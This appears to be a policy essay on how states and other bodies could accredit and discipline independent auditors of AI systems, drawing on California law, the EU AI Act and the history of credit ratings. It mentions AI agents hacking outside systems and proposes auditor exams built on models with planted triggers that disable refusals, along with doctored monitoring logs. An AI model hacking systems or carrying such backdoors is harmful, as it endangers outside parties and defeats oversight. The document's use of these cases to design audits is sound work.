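The Act exempts accountants who are in good standing and meet certain conditions from some of its disclosure and independence rules, because their profession has its own. When the agency decides that an accountant has broken the Act, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which licenses accountants, and the board must investigate and report back. An accountant could therefore put their whole practice at risk over one AI audit. But the board's expertise is in accounting, so it may struggle to judge whether an accountant tested an AI system's controls properly.

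### Voluntary designation

Unlike registration, designation as an independent verification organization (IVO) involves a judgment of the applicant's competence. Under SB 813, an applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider at least whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. Because applicants propose their own methods, two IVOs could test very different things.

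An IVO may not depend on the company it assesses for its operations or management, and it must reach its conclusions free of the company's control. The law doesn't limit how much of an IVO's income may come from one client. It expressly allows the assessed company to pay "reasonable market rates", as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the results.

The ban on payment by results stops a developer from offering, say, $1 million for a favourable report and $500,000 for an unfavourable one. But the developer may still pay the full $1 million for a critical report and hire somebody else the next year, so W in the reporting condition (what the client can take away from the auditor) hardly changes. The market rate may also be too low to pay for a proper audit, as it was for pollution audits in Gujarat. California officials could perhaps object that a fee that low was not "reasonable".

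The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and these must take account of:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in the application, audit reports or required disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate records
- lapses in cybersecurity
- other conduct that reasonably calls the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence into question

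These grounds cover auditors that don't look for problems as well as those that hide them, and the agency can act before a flaw has hurt anyone. But it will have difficulty finding out about such failures, because the annual report each IVO must send to the agency and the legislature has to cover only its methods, changes in its governance and funding that affect its independence, and changes to the information in its application. An earlier version of the bill would have required IVOs to report on whether existing measures against AI risks were adequate, according to the official summaries of successive versions.

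SB 813 applies to auditors of any AI system, including frontier models. Its criteria refer to a system or model "in operation", though, so it is unclear whether the agency will consider an applicant's ability to audit a model still in training. An IVO that loses its designation can keep auditing, because California does not require an IVO for any audit.

### What an audit is worth in court

SB 813 initially offered developers much more. In an early version, the attorney general would have approved private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, for renewable three-year terms, and these bodies would have certified AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care unless the victim produced evidence to the contrary.

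Legislators dropped the presumption when they replaced these bodies with IVOs. Under the final law, the fact that an audit was performed to a standard identified under the Act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

The change matters because a presumption makes every valid certificate worth about the same to a developer, however little work the auditor did. Suppose a developer faces a lawsuit that would cost it $400 million if it lost, and it has a 50% chance of losing without an audit. With a presumption, any valid certificate lowers that chance to 30%. The final wording lets a court consider how good the audit was, so a favourable report from a thorough auditor lowers the chance to 35%, and one from a lenient auditor only to 48%.

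| All figures invented | Thorough auditor | Lenient auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a favourable report | 60% | 95% |
| Saving from a favourable report, with the presumption | $80 million | $80 million |
| Expected saving, with the presumption | $48 million | $76 million |
| Saving from a favourable report, under the final wording | $60 million | $8 million |
| Expected saving, under the final wording | $36 million | $7.6 million |

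The developer does better with the lenient auditor under the presumption, but with the thorough one under the final wording. The
 second result holds only if an unfavourable report doesn't harm the developer.

But an unfavourable report can badly hurt the developer in court, because a victim's lawyer will want to show the jury any warning that the developer ignored. If such a report raised the chance of losing to 75%, hiring the thorough auditor would cost the developer $4 million on average, while hiring the lenient one would still save it $2.6 million, so the lenient auditor would again be the better choice. The developer can avoid this harm by fixing what the auditor finds, or by not hiring an auditor at all, which California law still allows. The final wording therefore reduces demand for lenient audits partly by reducing demand for all audits.

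The early version did have safeguards. Certifying bodies would have had to withdraw certificates from models that no longer met their requirements, and the attorney general could have declined to renew the term of a body that was too lenient. Losing the power to issue valuable certificates would have been a severe penalty, but the attorney general would first have had to notice the leniency.

Mondaq calls the meaning of the final phrase unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Read literally, the clause concerns whether an audit took place, not what it found. It also doesn't require the auditor to be an IVO, so a developer might get the same benefit from an auditor that isn't one.

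### Business objections

TechNet complained that the Illinois audits lack national standards. The complaint applies at least as well to SB 813, because IVOs use their own methods. The law partly addresses this by requiring the agency to consider existing standards, align its criteria with them where practicable, and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

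Businesses also tend to object to paying twice for the same check. SB 813 directs the agency to accept, where practicable, audits that a company has already obtained under similar rules, if they meet the Act's requirements. Mondaq expects this to save money for companies that already have audits such as SOC 2 reports. The allegations against Delve are a reason for the agency to review those reports before accepting them.

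Trade groups had argued that auditors should face consequences for misconduct, and AB 1405 now imposes some. Developers kept the concessions that probably matter most to them. They don't have to hire an auditor, and SB 813 creates no liability solely for failing to meet one of its standards.

### The governor's deadlines

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom moved the agency's deadlines forward. Summaries of his order give conflicting dates for the registry, and some confuse it with the earlier deadline for IVOs. The dates in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) are these:

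| Task | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish application rules, criteria and suspension procedures for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Set up the auditor registry | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws | None | 16 November 2026 |

The ban on unregistered audits still begins in January 2029, because the order changes the agency's timetable but not the statute. Registration will be voluntary for about 13 months before the ban begins.

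### California's proposal for licences

The order directed the agency to consider whether the state should make large frontier developers embed IVOs in their offices for periodic audits. The agency answered in a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Newsom released on 18 November. The agency consulted four outside experts and the state's emergency services office in writing it, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

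CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes a report that recommends that California license independent verification organizations (IVOs) and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or technical expertise. Developers would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. IVOs would also check each developer's plan for shutting down its models in an emergency.

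| | Registration (AB 1405) | Designation (SB 813) | Proposed licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which auditors need it | Those that check compliance with California law | None | Those that do the new compulsory assessments |
| Basis for granting it | Disclosure | Expertise and independence | Expertise and independence |
| Must developers hire such an auditor? | No | No | Yes, if they are large frontier developers |
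| What the state can withdraw | The right to do covered audits | An official title | The right to do compulsory assessments |

The order had also asked about checking developers' safety reports against whatever standards an IVO considered adequate. Under the report's proposal, the state would set the standards instead. IVOs would turn them into test procedures and send regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Illinois officials have no right to unredacted findings. That right would stop developers from using redactions to keep findings from the state, although an IVO could still leave a finding out of its report.

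Losing a licence could cost an auditor far more than losing a voluntary title. Suppose an auditor has found a flaw and the developer will withdraw $3 million of business if it reports it. If the auditor would lose only a title worth $2 million for hiding the flaw, even certain punishment wouldn't make reporting pay. If it would lose a licence worth $20 million, a 15% chance of revocation would be enough to make the costs equal. (These figures are invented.)

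The podcast host Rob Wiblin emphasises another part of the report, under which companies would have to prove that they comply with the rules, and a court could make that proof a condition of developing their models further (Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*). An IVO could then delay a model by refusing to approve the developer's work, which comes much closer to Kraakman's requirement that a gatekeeper be able to stop misconduct. But a company that could lose months over an unfavourable verdict would also have more reason to look for a lenient IVO, unless the state assigned one, as the report suggests it might.

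The report focuses on catastrophic risks and doesn't cover discrimination or harm to children. Its co-authors argue that a system of credentialed auditors would make it easier to test for other harms later.

None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has welcomed the idea of independent verification. A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, but Wiblin describes two faster routes. An urgency bill takes effect when the governor signs it, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A bill passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. Wiblin also warns that there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every leading developer in depth.

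Wiblin expects companies to challenge such laws in court, partly on free-speech grounds. A licensing rule would be most vulnerable if it stopped unlicensed researchers from publishing criticism of a model. Legislators could reduce that risk by requiring a licence only for assessments that the law requires.

### Federal proposals

Congress has not created a licence for AI auditors. The Great American AI Act is a bipartisan discussion draft in the House of Representatives, a text circulated for comment before a bill is introduced. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) reported in July that the draft proposes third-party audits and new transparency duties, and would override state laws on AI development for three years. The audits would presumably apply to frontier developers, since the draft concerns AI development. The override might suspend the Illinois audit requirement, but AB 1405 would be more likely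 to survive because it regulates auditors rather than AI development.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers may give government agencies access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before wider release. The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing of models.

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would make oversight compulsory, but The Next Web reported that evaluators would not need a licence and that the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

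If evaluators did not need a licence, small non-profits could start work without waiting for official approval, which is an advantage while qualified people are scarce. But officials would have no licence to revoke if an evaluator hid a flaw. General laws on fraud and deception would still apply, with their existing weaknesses.

### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act relies on notified bodies, the kind of private certifier that TÜV Rheinland was for PIP's breast implants. A national authority designates each body and can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. The body must be independent of the companies it assesses and may not advise them on the systems under assessment. It must also carry liability insurance unless its government accepts the liability.

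The company usually chooses and pays its notified body, so it has much of the power a client has over an auditor, but the Act makes opinion shopping harder. A company applying for a certificate has to declare that it hasn't made the same application to another notified body, and a body that refuses a certificate has to tell the others. These rules should stop a company from secretly trying several bodies, but it can still go to the most lenient one first.

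Notified bodies assess only some of the AI systems that the Act calls "high-risk". The systems they assess include AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices, and some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. The makers of most other high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, check their own compliance.

The Act's rules on notified bodies have applied since 2 August 2025, but the duties that would bring them most of their work start later. Under amendments the EU agreed in 2026, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

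The Act gives notified bodies no role in auditing frontier models themselves, so a frontier developer would deal with one only if it sold a high-risk system that needed one. A separate chapter on general-purpose models requires developers of the most powerful ones to evaluate them, and lets the European Commission do evaluations itself or appoint independent experts. A voluntary code of practice published in 2025 commits its signatories to using independent outside evaluators in some cases. The code lists the qualifications an evaluator needs, but it lets developers decide who meets them, and it excuses a developer that searches early and finds nobody suitable.

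### International certification and the UK roadmap

ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in July 2025, sets out what firms that certify companies under another standard, ISO/IEC 42001, need to know about AI and how they should conduct the audit. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has a system for managing its AI work, with assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews.

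National accreditation bodies can use the standard to decide which certifiers to approve. Their assessors may accompany a certifier's staff on an audit and watch them work, whereas PCAOB inspectors only read the papers afterwards. But the client can prepare for the visit, and certifiers can sell certificates without accreditation. Customers have to check whether the firm that issued a certificate is accredited, and the Delve affair suggests that many don't.

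At least one frontier developer has used this system. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that an accredited certifier had approved its management system under ISO/IEC 42001. Such a certificate shows that a company has a process for handling risks, but it doesn't establish that a particular model is safe, because a company with excellent procedures could still release a model with a flaw that its tests missed.

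Britain has taken a slower approach. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, covers organisations that check AI systems across the economy. It proposed to start with individual auditors, by bringing industry and other groups together to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills they need. These could later support professional certification. The government also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

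Auditors of frontier developers could follow the British code, but the roadmap doesn't require any developer to hire an auditor or give one access. In November 2026 a parliamentary committee still listed the lack of independent verification of safety claims, and of legal powers to obtain access to models, among the gaps in British regulation (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026)).

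## Designing accreditation that can discipline auditors

California can remove a bad auditor from its register, but officials will mostly have to rely on complaints to find one. To keep auditors honest, an accreditor has to do more: decide whom to admit, set duties, look for poor work, punish it in proportion, remove the worst offenders and hear their appeals. In the reporting condition, admission gives an auditor something valuable to lose (S), and detection sets the chance of losing it (pS). If either is close to zero, raising the other does little to discipline the auditor.

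### Whom to admit

An accreditor can approve firms, individual auditors or testing methods. An accredited firm can pay fines and keep records for years, but its best people may leave soon after it is approved, and owners who lose accreditation can start again under a new name. Individual auditors keep their accreditation when they change employers, so an auditor who decides to drop a finding risks their career. But a firm's managers may pressure a junior auditor and let that auditor take the blame. Approving methods, such as a standard set of hacking tests, makes results easier to compare and repeat. But tests go out of date quickly, developers can tune models to pass them, and an auditor can still omit an approved test's result from its report.

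Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting both individuals and organisations. Individuals would first show basic competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then earn endorsements in specialities such as biosecurity. An organisation's accreditation would depend on its accredited staff and its quality controls. Requiring an accredited person to sign each audit would cost little, and there is evidence from financial auditing that signatures improve results.

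Qualifications are a poor guide to whether an auditor can find a dangerous flaw. An exam on models with planted faults would test this more directly. The accreditor could give some copies of a model a hidden trigger that switches off their refusals, or doctor a set of monitoring logs, and then give candidates a fixed time to find the faults. Some copies should be clean, so that nobody can pass by reporting a fault every time.

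Suppose 20 teams apply. Eight are careful and find each fault 80% of the time, and 12 are mediocre and find each one 50% of the time. The exam contains ten faults. With a pass mark of seven, the accreditor admits about seven careful teams and two mediocre ones. With a pass mark of nine, it admits about three careful teams and probably no mediocre ones. (These figures are invented.)

The exam measures skill but not honesty, because a candidate has no client to offend. It affects the reporting condition only indirectly, by making the credential harder to earn and so more painful to lose. It would also be expensive to run, because candidates would share the old faults and the accreditor would need new ones for each round. Artificial faults may also be easier to find than natural ones.

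### Conflicts and records

Once an auditor is accredited, conflict-of-interest rules can reduce W, the value of what the client can take away. One such rule would cap the share of an auditor's income that comes from a single client. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions treat 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees as the danger point. An auditor that served the White House accord's six signatories equally, at 17% each, would exceed both limits. It would need at least seven equal clients to meet the 15% limit. An accreditor could set a higher limit, or auditors could do more work for companies outside frontier AI.

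Cooling-off periods apply when people move between developers and auditors. They make it harder for a developer to reward an auditor with a job, but they also exclude people who know how the developer works. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a recent employee of the developer do a narrow technical task on an audit but not lead it. They would also bar lead auditors from holding shares in the developer, but would only require other team members to disclose theirs. A stricter rule could exclude many experts, some of whom own shares in private companies and can't sell them quickly.

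The accreditor should require the auditor to keep its working records and the developer to keep a copy of the tested system, because every later step depends on them. The stored material will include secrets and dangerous test results, which make it a target for theft, so the most sensitive parts may have to stay sealed on the developer's premises.

Records are more useful if the auditor has registered its plans in advance. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. If an auditor registers 20 tests and reports on 18, an inspector knows to ask about the other two, which a backcheck of the report alone might not reveal. Auditors would still need freedom to follow unexpected leads, so they should be allowed to depart from the plan if they explain why.

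### How many audits to backcheck

The accreditor could pay a second auditor to repeat part of a finished audit, as college technicians did in the Gujarat experiment. Backchecks deter an auditor from hiding a flaw if

(share of audits backchecked) × (chance that a backcheck exposes the false report) × (cost of the sanction) > W

Suppose an auditor has found a serious flaw and would lose $1.2 million of business by reporting it. If the auditor doesn't report it, a backcheck has a 60% chance of exposing the omission.

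| Share of audits backchecked (all figures invented) | Sanction needed to outweigh the lost business |
|---|---|
| 5% | $40 million |
| 10% | $20 million |
| 20% | $10 million |
| 40% | $5 million |
| 100% | $2 million |

Doubling the share of audits checked halves the sanction needed to deter an auditor. Threatening a bigger sanction is cheaper for the accreditor than checking more audits, because a full backcheck may cost as much as the original audit. If there are 30 audits a year at $1 million each, checking 20% of them costs $6 million and checking 40% costs $12 million. But a sanction can't take more than the auditor has. If an auditor's accreditation is worth $10 million and it has few other assets, the accreditor has to check more than a fifth of audits.

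The accreditor also has to distinguish flaws the auditor concealed from flaws it honestly missed. Suppose 30% of models have a serious flaw and a careful auditor misses 10% of those. If the accreditor checks 20% of audits and removes any auditor that missed a flaw, a careful auditor that does ten audits a year has about a 6% chance of removal each year. Many good auditors would not accept that risk. Severe sanctions should therefore require evidence that the auditor knew about the flaw or skipped work it had promised. The retained records are the most likely source of that evidence.

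### When only three auditors exist

The calculation assumes that the accreditor will carry out its threat. With 20 auditors, it can remove one and leave the others to take over that auditor's clients. With only three, it would face the same pressure to relent that has protected the Big Four. If everyone expects it to remove a guilty auditor only one time in four, the threat will deter less than the calculation implies.

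| Situation (all figures invented) | Cost of the sanction | Chance the accreditor imposes it | Chance a backcheck exposes the false report | Share of audits it must backcheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 auditors, removal | $10 million | 100% | 60% | 20% |
| Three auditors, removal | $10 million | 25% | 60% | 80% |
| Three auditors, removal, friendly checkers | $10 million | 25% | 30% | 160%, which is impossible |
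| Three auditors, ban on new clients | $6 million | 100% | 60% | 33% |

The third row allows for auditors going easy on one another, since each knows that the other two will check its own work. They might also be too harsh, because an auditor gains business when a rival loses its accreditation. The accreditor could reduce both problems by using its own staff or academics for some of the checks.

The last row shows why an accreditor needs sanctions short of removal. A ban on new clients costs the auditor less than removal would, but in a small market it deters more because the accreditor is more likely to impose it. Other options include fines, extra backchecks at the auditor's expense and suspension of the person who signed the report. Suspending an individual is especially useful when there are few firms, though a firm whose only expert in biological weapons is suspended may have to stop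 that work.

Publishing findings about auditors adds a reputational penalty at little expense. The accreditor should name the auditor and describe what went wrong, even if it has to withhold the developer's secrets. Auditors will fight harder over each finding if it will be published, which slows the process and takes up the accreditor's staff time.

An auditor that faces removal should be able to appeal to people who had no part in the original decision. Appeals protect auditors that made honest mistakes. They also protect strict auditors, because a developer that dislikes an auditor's findings might complain to the accreditor, and the accreditor might give in. But if every sanction waits for the appeal, a guilty auditor can go on winning clients for years. To prevent this, the accreditor could publish its finding and stop the auditor from taking new clients during the appeal.

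### The warning from credit ratings

Reserving some work for accredited auditors strengthens the threat of losing accreditation, but it also creates demand for their reports regardless of quality. American regulators created this problem with credit ratings.

For most of their history, rating agencies sold their opinions to investors. Brookings' *Credit rating agency reform is incomplete* traces the use of ratings in regulation back to 1936. In 1975 the SEC created the category of "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", and brokers could use only ratings from agencies in this category to calculate how much capital they had to hold. According to a Cato Institute article, the SEC immediately admitted the three incumbents, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, and banking and insurance regulators then adopted the category too. The economist Lawrence White told the Senate Banking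 Committee that regulation had given the agencies' judgments the force of law and that the category had become a barrier to entry. At the end of 2000, still only three agencies were recognised.

The law professor Frank Partnoy has argued since 1999 that official recognition changed what credit rating agencies were selling. A rating used to be information, worth paying for only if investors trusted it. Once the rules referred to ratings, a good one became a "regulatory license" that gave an issuer access to buyers who could not otherwise hold its bonds. Partnoy (2017) argues in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* that the agencies grew more profitable and less informative as these licenses spread.

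Buyers did not necessarily object to generous ratings, since a bank could hold less capital against a highly rated security. Official status reduced R, the reputational loss in the reporting condition, because an agency that nobody trusted could still sell ratings that issuers needed. Official status also hurt potential rivals. Reason Foundation's *Unfinished Business* argues that independent analysts struggled to sell research to investors who could already see issuer-paid ratings for free.

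The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules. Regulators replaced them with general definitions of creditworthiness, formulas and judgments by other third parties, according to the Office of Financial Research's *Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation* (2016). Banks, for example, must now assess for themselves whether a borrower can repay, and may use a rating only as one source of evidence. But seven years after the Act, Partnoy still found ratings in federal laws on highway and water projects, and in the investment policies of states, cities and pension funds.

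Dodd-Frank also created an office within the SEC to examine the rating agencies every year. It found many failures, but its reports mostly didn't identify the agencies responsible, so the findings did little to their reputations. Brookings noted in 2016 that in every report since the examinations began, the SEC had stated that it had not determined whether any finding was a "material regulatory deficiency". Competition also barely changed. The three leading agencies still had 96% of the market in 2013, according to *Downgrading Rating Agency Reform* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2013). Moody's had an operating margin of 42% in 2015.

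Partnoy claims that ratings have little or no informational value. This is probably too strong, since lower-rated bonds do default more often, and bond prices fell after downgrades both before and after the Act. Some of the fall may come from investors whose own rules force them to sell. There is better support for his argument that a private verdict is very hard to remove once laws, contracts and investment policies refer to it. He offers this as a warning to policymakers who might rely on private bodies in other fields.

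An AI law could reduce the danger by making officials read an audit and decide for themselves, rather than treat a certificate as automatic permission to release a model. Accreditation could expire every few years. Established auditors such as METR and Accenture should have to take the same exam as newcomers, because the SEC's decision to admit the incumbent credit rating agencies helped them dominate their market for decades.

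### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark propose going further than licensing auditors. Governments would license private regulators, which could write rules for AI companies, monitor them and penalise them. Each company would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one, and could switch. The government would set the outcomes regulators had to achieve, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and leave the methods to them. A regulator that failed to achieve those outcomes could lose its licence.

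Hadfield and Clark's proposal responds to two problems. Governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and companies that write their own rules make choices about public risk that voters never approved. Competition between regulators is supposed to attract money and talent into better ways of supervising AI. The regulators are meant to compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because all of them would have to meet the government's target to keep their licences.

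One proposal uses biological weapons as an example. A government would announce a date by which developers must hire a licensed company to look for weaknesses in their models by attacking them. A group of experts would license companies whose tests justify high confidence that a model doesn't help terrorists make certain toxins. The experts would define "high confidence" and revise the definition as they learned more.

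Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators might help their clients cheat and that governments might not pay for proper supervision, as happened with credit ratings and with Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. They also acknowledge that competition is hard to sustain where only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI. They claim that a government could watch five or ten regulators instead of, say, 1,000 companies. That is an advantage with medical devices or hiring software, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so there might be as many regulators to watch as companies.

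Legislatures have taken up versions of the idea. AI Frontiers reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot that lets the state approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help developers in court but not fully protect them.

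### Freedman's case and Scholl's objection

Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that has promoted IVOs in several states. His most persuasive argument draws on the summer of 2026, when AI agents from several developers hacked outside systems. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) pointed out that the public knew about the hacks only because the companies had chosen to disclose them, and that no independent institution would have found out otherwise.

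Fathom also wants IVOs to settle disputes over facts. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, cites the federal government's order that Anthropic cut off access to its Fable 5 model days after launch. Anthropic disputed the danger, and no neutral party could say who was right. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a model in which the government sets safety standards, licensed IVOs compete to verify compliance, and developers volunteer for verification in return for public trust and clearer legal treatment.

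Keller Scholl objects that an IVO that does more than the government's minimum will lose business to one that doesn't, because developers want certificates quickly and cheaply. Officials could assign IVOs to developers at random, but Scholl argues that this would remove the competition that is supposed to make IVOs innovate. He also doubts that independent findings would stay out of politics, since vaccines are politically contested despite good evidence that they are safe.

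Whether competition is harmful depends largely on how soon the government can see bad results. Suppose self-driving cars under a strict regulator have 100 accidents a year, and cars under a lenient one have 150 over the same distance. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap, so officials could act within a year or two. A regulator that expected this would have good reason not to be lenient, and Hadfield and Clark's system could work as intended.

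Now suppose, using invented figures, that a strict IVO leaves a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe each year and a lenient one leaves a 3% chance. The lenient IVO has an 86% chance of completing a five-year licence without a catastrophe. If its licence is worth $20 million, leniency adds only $0.4 million a year to its expected losses, even if the government is certain to revoke the licence after a catastrophe. Leniency is therefore profitable if it brings in $1 million of extra business a year. Scholl's objection is convincing for harms of this kind, and the catastrophe would have happened by the time the government could judge the IVO by its results.

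Officials could judge IVOs by other evidence, such as how many planted faults they find and how often backchecks confirm their reports. They could also count smaller incidents, though that would give developers and IVOs a reason to hide them. All of these measures require officials to understand how an audit works, a skill that governments are said to lack. Hadfield and Clark's example also requires this skill, because their experts would license companies based on the quality of the companies' testing, not the number of terrorist attacks.

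Scholl's dilemma about random assignment may be avoidable. Officials could assign audits by lottery but give more entries to IVOs that had found more planted faults. IVOs would then compete for work by getting better at finding problems, and a developer couldn't choose a lenient one. This would be difficult with only three IVOs, and it would work only if developers had to take part, because under Fathom's voluntary model a developer that drew a strict IVO could leave.

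Freedman's argument about discovery doesn't depend on competition. An auditor assigned by lottery and paid from a public fund could find undisclosed incidents just as well as one that won the developer's business.

### An auditor of auditors

Somebody would have to plant the faults, commission the backchecks and publish the results. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues proposed a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. That month, Brundage also launched AVERI, an institute to promote outside audits (Fortune, 2026).

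The body would set standards for AI auditors, accredit them, examine their work and revoke their credentials if necessary. It could also fine auditors or refer serious cases to the authorities. Governments would give final approval to its standards. As a private organisation, it could pay more than government salaries, which would help it compete with developers and auditors for the same small group of recruits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that it could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. PCAOB inspectors mostly review the auditor's working papers, so repeating the audit would be a more demanding check.

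To make the body harder to capture, the proposal includes several sources of funding, a board with many members from outside the AI and auditing industries, and a role for more than one government in appointing and removing board members. No single government could then replace the whole board, as the SEC nearly did with the PCAOB's in 2025. But governments that disagree about AI might block each other's appointments, and the United States may be unwilling to let foreign officials help oversee the auditors of American companies.

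An accreditation body for AI auditors would be harder to fund than the PCAOB, which collects compulsory fees from many listed companies. If six developers split a $30 million budget equally, each would pay $5 million, and losing one would cut the budget by a sixth. As with a pooled audit fund, the fees would have to be compulsory, and a fixed formula would stop developers from bargaining over them after a critical finding. Public money or fees from other AI companies would make the body less dependent on the developers.

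Google supports an idea that sounds similar. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Walker (2026) suggests an independent organisation, with industry backing and federal oversight, that would set safety standards for frontier models and verify voluntary audits. It could start sooner because it would need less legislation. But revoking an auditor's credential is a weak threat if developers are free to hire an unaccredited auditor or none, and companies that finance the organisation may expect a say in its standards.

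Brundage and colleagues accept that creating a body with legal powers will take time. Meanwhile, they want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of auditors' work, including whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. It would help to know this before designing penalties for inaccurate audits, because if competent auditors often disagree, a backcheck can't reliably show which of them is wrong.

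### Strict entry and scarce experts

A very strict entry exam can admit so few auditors that the threat of removing one is hard to believe, as when a pass mark of nine admitted only three auditors, all excellent, in the earlier example. A pass mark of seven admitted nine auditors, including two mediocre ones that the accreditor could later catch and remove. The easier exam may produce better audits in the long run, but only if the accreditor does enough backchecks; otherwise, it should prefer the harder exam.

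The accreditor could also divide the work so that fewer people need every skill. Brundage and colleagues would let specialists without a credential do limited technical tasks under an accredited lead auditor, who would be responsible for the whole audit. They also want to train academics, many of whom already have the technical skills and have never worked for a developer. But when more organisations share an audit, each can more easily blame another for a missed flaw.

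Legislators could also phase in the rules. New York's RAISE Act makes developers describe how they use outside assessors but doesn't require them to hire any. Schwab, in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, proposes requiring assessments by accredited assessors, but letting developers choose their own assessors for about 18 months while the state sets up the scheme. A transition gives new auditors time to train. The law should set the transition's end date in advance, because auditors who had built a business under the looser rules would lobby to extend them.

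Auditors can also try to regulate themselves. In December 2023, researchers and auditors launched the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) reported that the association planned a code of conduct, training and eventually a certificate. Its founders included Shea Brown, who runs the auditing firm BABL AI, and Rumman Chowdhury, a former Twitter executive. They wanted auditors to answer to the public or a regulator, not to the company they audit, and to have no financial ties that could compromise them.

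Rules of this kind can make an audit less effective even when auditors follow them willingly. Semafor reported that the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit from which METR grew, shared few details of its approach during an early audit of Anthropic's models in order to stay impartial. Anthropic later concluded that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour by giving them more information at the start. Auditors have to cooperate with a developer to understand its systems, so a code has to distinguish this cooperation from letting the developer shape the conclusions.

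A professional association can act without waiting for legislation, and its members know which shortcuts other auditors take. But it can only withdraw membership, and an expelled auditor can keep working for any developer still willing to hire it. Expulsion would be a serious threat if a state required membership by law, for example by making the association's certificate a condition of accreditation. Established auditors would then control who could compete with them, so the state would need to approve the entry rules and hear appeals from rejected applicants.
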